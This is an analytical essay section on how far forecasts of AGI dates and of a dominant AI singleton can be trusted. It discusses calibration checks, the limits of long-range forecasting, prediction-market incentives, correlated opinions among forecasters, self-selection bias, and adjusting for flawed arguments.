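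*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their forecast dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The forecaster's own records are the best place to check such changes. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complains that newspapers made substantial errors when they reported its move to later dates.

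Moving both up and down isn't enough to show that a forecaster is calibrated either, since someone who overreacts to every headline also does that. The size of the changes provides a further test. If a calibrated forecaster starts at probability p and the question eventually resolves, the squares of all the changes along the way should add up to p(1 − p) on average. For a starting probability of 50%, that is 0.25. When the Metaculus median for a singleton fell from 50% to 33%, the square of that one change was 0.029. That is more than a tenth of the total expected by the time the question resolves, although no obvious news explained the drop.

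### Forecasts over decades and centuries

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) provides some of the best evidence on forecasts over decades. It scores forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Both subjects were fairly easy tests because they usually change slowly. The emergence of a singleton after superintelligence would be harder to forecast because it would be abrupt and unprecedented.

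Luke Muehlhauser looked at past forecasts for ten or more years ahead in *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), a report for Open Philanthropy, and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, few gave probabilities, and there was rarely a simple forecasting method to compare them with. With so little good evidence, nobody knows whether long-range forecasting works well or badly.

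We have no evidence of how accurate forecasts are over two centuries. Nobody in 1826 left a set of precise questions about 2026 with a probability for each, and we could have learned little from a single success or failure anyway. Suppose one forecaster's 70% predictions come true 70% of the time and another's only 60% of the time. We would need about 175 independent questions to tell them apart by the usual statistical standards.

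Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to long-range questions. A participant in the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* gives superforecasters' AI dates little weight, partly because they were selected using questions about near-term political events. The same doubt applies to AI systems that make forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander reported in July 2026 that these systems were about as good as the best humans at short-range questions, but that there was less data on long-term or very strange events. Two of the systems put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose political allies are working for such a treaty, guessed that the systems were not good at this kind of question. He may be right, but he admits that he rejected their advice the first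 time it really challenged him.

### Questions nobody may be able to settle

A singleton has no comparable past case, so forecasters rely on very different pictures of the world. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. The two groups largely agreed on whether AI would beat humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the worried group giving it an 88% chance and the sceptics 90%. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

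A deadline of 2226 falls between those dates, so the typical member of only one group would call the claim more likely than not. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of views about AI's power, although AI could become the main force without forming a singleton. No early test is likely to settle the disagreement. The participants searched for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates of existential risk together, and one of the best would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

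Some outcomes would also leave nobody to declare the result. Suppose a trader thinks an AI singleton has a 50% chance of forming, and that the market would disappear in half of the futures where one forms. A bet on "yes" then pays out in 25% of all futures and a bet on "no" in 50%. "Yes" wins in a third of the futures where anyone gets paid, so the trader would pay only 33% of the payout for a "yes" bet, despite thinking a singleton has a 50% chance.

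Traders also have little reason to correct even a badly wrong price for a distant event, because at a 5% annual return, $100 paid in fifty years is worth less than $9 today. Manifold's use of play money weakens the incentive further. Organisers of the 2022 tournament tried to avoid the wait by rewarding people for predicting what other forecasters would say. This encourages effort, but forecasters who share a mistake can still score well.

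Astral Codex Ten also warns that traders look for gaps between a market's exact rules and what readers think it means. The Metaculus singleton question has such a gap, because its rules are about producing half the world's output, while readers may think it is about ruling the world.

Metaculus has found that its AI forecasts clearly beat simple baselines, and it disputes a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts were close to chance. But its analysis covers only questions that have resolved, so it can't include a question about a singleton after superintelligence.

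### Shared arguments and interested forecasters

People who read the same books and blogs make the same mistakes, so a forecast by 59 people contains fewer than 59 independent opinions. If every pair of forecasters' errors has correlation r, then n forecasters are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For 59 people, that is about two independent forecasters if the correlation is 0.5, and between four and five if it is 0.2.

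Nobody has measured the correlation for singleton forecasts, but there are signs that it is high for forecasts of AI dates. *AI timelines deference* analyses Sam Clarke's survey of whose judgment people rely on. Most answers fit into a few clusters, including ones around Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and one consisting of Kokotajlo alone. Mowshowitz describes many people revising their dates in November 2026 after reading the same METR report. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative things forecasters could learn by 2030 was whether their peers had changed their minds. They think the most likely explanation is that people trust their peers to notice new evidence, which is sensible but makes their opinions less independent.

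Who makes forecasts and which ones get published can also bias the dates. Among predictions made since 2000 in AI Impacts' dataset, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. People who choose to work on AGI probably expect it sooner than most, and AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* estimates that this bias is on the scale of decades. Exciting predictions are also more likely to be published, and AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that this makes public dates too early by less than a decade.

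So far, however, the optimists look closer to the truth. The Metaculus forecast for the first general AI is now 2030. Self-selection shows which way a group probably leans, but it doesn't show that the group is wrong. For singletons, even the direction of the lean is hard to guess, since people may write about them because they think one is likely, or because they fear one and want to prevent it.

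AI developers have a financial interest in their own forecasts, since an early date can attract investors and staff even if the company sincerely believes it. Anthropic officially predicted powerful AI by early 2027, which is at least soon enough to check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance at around 6%, though it gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all.

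Forecasts can also change what they predict. If a government hears that the first superintelligence will probably rule the world, it may race to build it, which makes a singleton more likely, or negotiate limits, which may make one less likely. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, six worried forecasters lowered their estimates of existential risk, and three of them cited new attention to AI from policymakers and the public. If warnings helped cause that attention, they became less accurate by reducing the risk they described.

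In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues said that their dates would from then on assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. The forecast therefore no longer has to account for how people react to it, but if governments do slow AI down, nobody will be able to score the forecast.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) explain in *Probing the Improbable* why a calculated probability is different from the probability a reader should believe. An argument may use a false theory, a poor model of a correct theory, or bad arithmetic. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

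P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report on the safety of a particle collider calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, and one such report in a thousand contains a serious flaw. A flaw is then a million times as likely as the calculated disaster. The real risk may still be tiny, but the report alone can't establish that.

Allowing for the chance that a forecast's method is wrong matters most when the forecast is near 0% or 100%, because it can multiply the small probability given to one of the outcomes. Extending the survey of AI researchers gives a 99% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2226. If there is a 10% chance that this method is unsound, and the reader would then fall back on Davidson's 35%, the forecast drops to 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 35%, or about 93%, and the chance of no superintelligence rises from 1% to about 7%. Hanson puts the chance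 of a sudden takeover at "much less than one percent". If that means 0.1%, and there is a 10% chance that his reasoning fails and the true figure is 5%, the chance rises to about 0.6%, or six times as high.

Allowing for mistakes changes a mid-range forecast less than an extreme one. Suppose the 40% forecast for superintelligence and a singleton has a 30% chance of resting on a serious mistake, and the reader would then fall back on the historical rate for world rule, which ranges from 4% to 33% depending on where the count starts. The adjusted forecast is between 29% and 38%. The fallback shouldn't be zero, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

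Allowing for mistakes in this way is reasonable because researchers have made them. Armstrong and Sotala misread a column, and the AI Futures Project published the wrong curve. Lifland has long adjusted for errors he can't identify. According to Lifland and colleagues, an earlier model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he put his own median at 2030, and in August 2026 he still thought the later date looked more accurate.

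### Four forecasts put to the test

The table applies the simpler tests to two forecasts about AI's abilities and two about a single dominant AI.

| Forecast | Scored record on similar questions | Revisions | When anyone could check it | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First general AI in April 2030 (Metaculus) | Yes, over short periods | Earlier, twice in 2026 | When a system passes the tests | About 1,900 |
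| Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) | Yes, marked by the forecasters | Both ways | End of 2027 | 6 |
| 33% that one system produces over half of world output (Metaculus) | None | Down | Five years after transformative AI | 59 |
| 75% that one superintelligence outgrows every government (Anthis) | None | Up, twice | No date | 1 |

A forecast that passes all of these tests can still be wrong, and the 75% estimate could be right. But learning that Anthis has lowered the 75% to 60% gives a reader much less reason to change plans than learning that the 2027 forecast has failed.

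### A single number, a range or nothing

Some people think nobody should put a number on such events. In 1937 the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that there was no scientific basis for calculating probabilities for matters like the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead: "We simply do not know." Whether a singleton will exist by 2226 is harder to forecast than the price of copper. People also tend to drop the conditions when they repeat a published 40%, and anyone who hasn't seen the guesses behind it may mistake it for a measurement.

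Others accept numbers but want a range, or several weighted estimates, as one of Davidson's reviewers did.

The main reply is that people have to act anyway. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm if a singleton formed. It is worth buying if the probability of a singleton is above 10%. Every value in a 25–55% range is above that, so nobody needs to choose between them. One sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study similarly said that a 1% and a 25% risk of catastrophe should lead to the same policy because both are far too high.

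If the safeguard would prevent only $2.5 billion of harm, it is worth buying if the probability is above 40%, and the range no longer settles the decision because it includes figures on both sides of 40%. The government must still buy the safeguard or not, and refusing has the same effect as believing that the probability is below 40%. A rule such as "assume the highest figure in the range" still chooses a probability, 55%. Using words instead of numbers doesn't avoid the choice either, because readers will interpret phrases like Bostrom's "highly unlikely" as different percentages.

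The reply shows that a decision requires a probability estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate is reliable. Anyone who publishes a probability range for a singleton should therefore also say which decisions would change depending on which value in that range is used.
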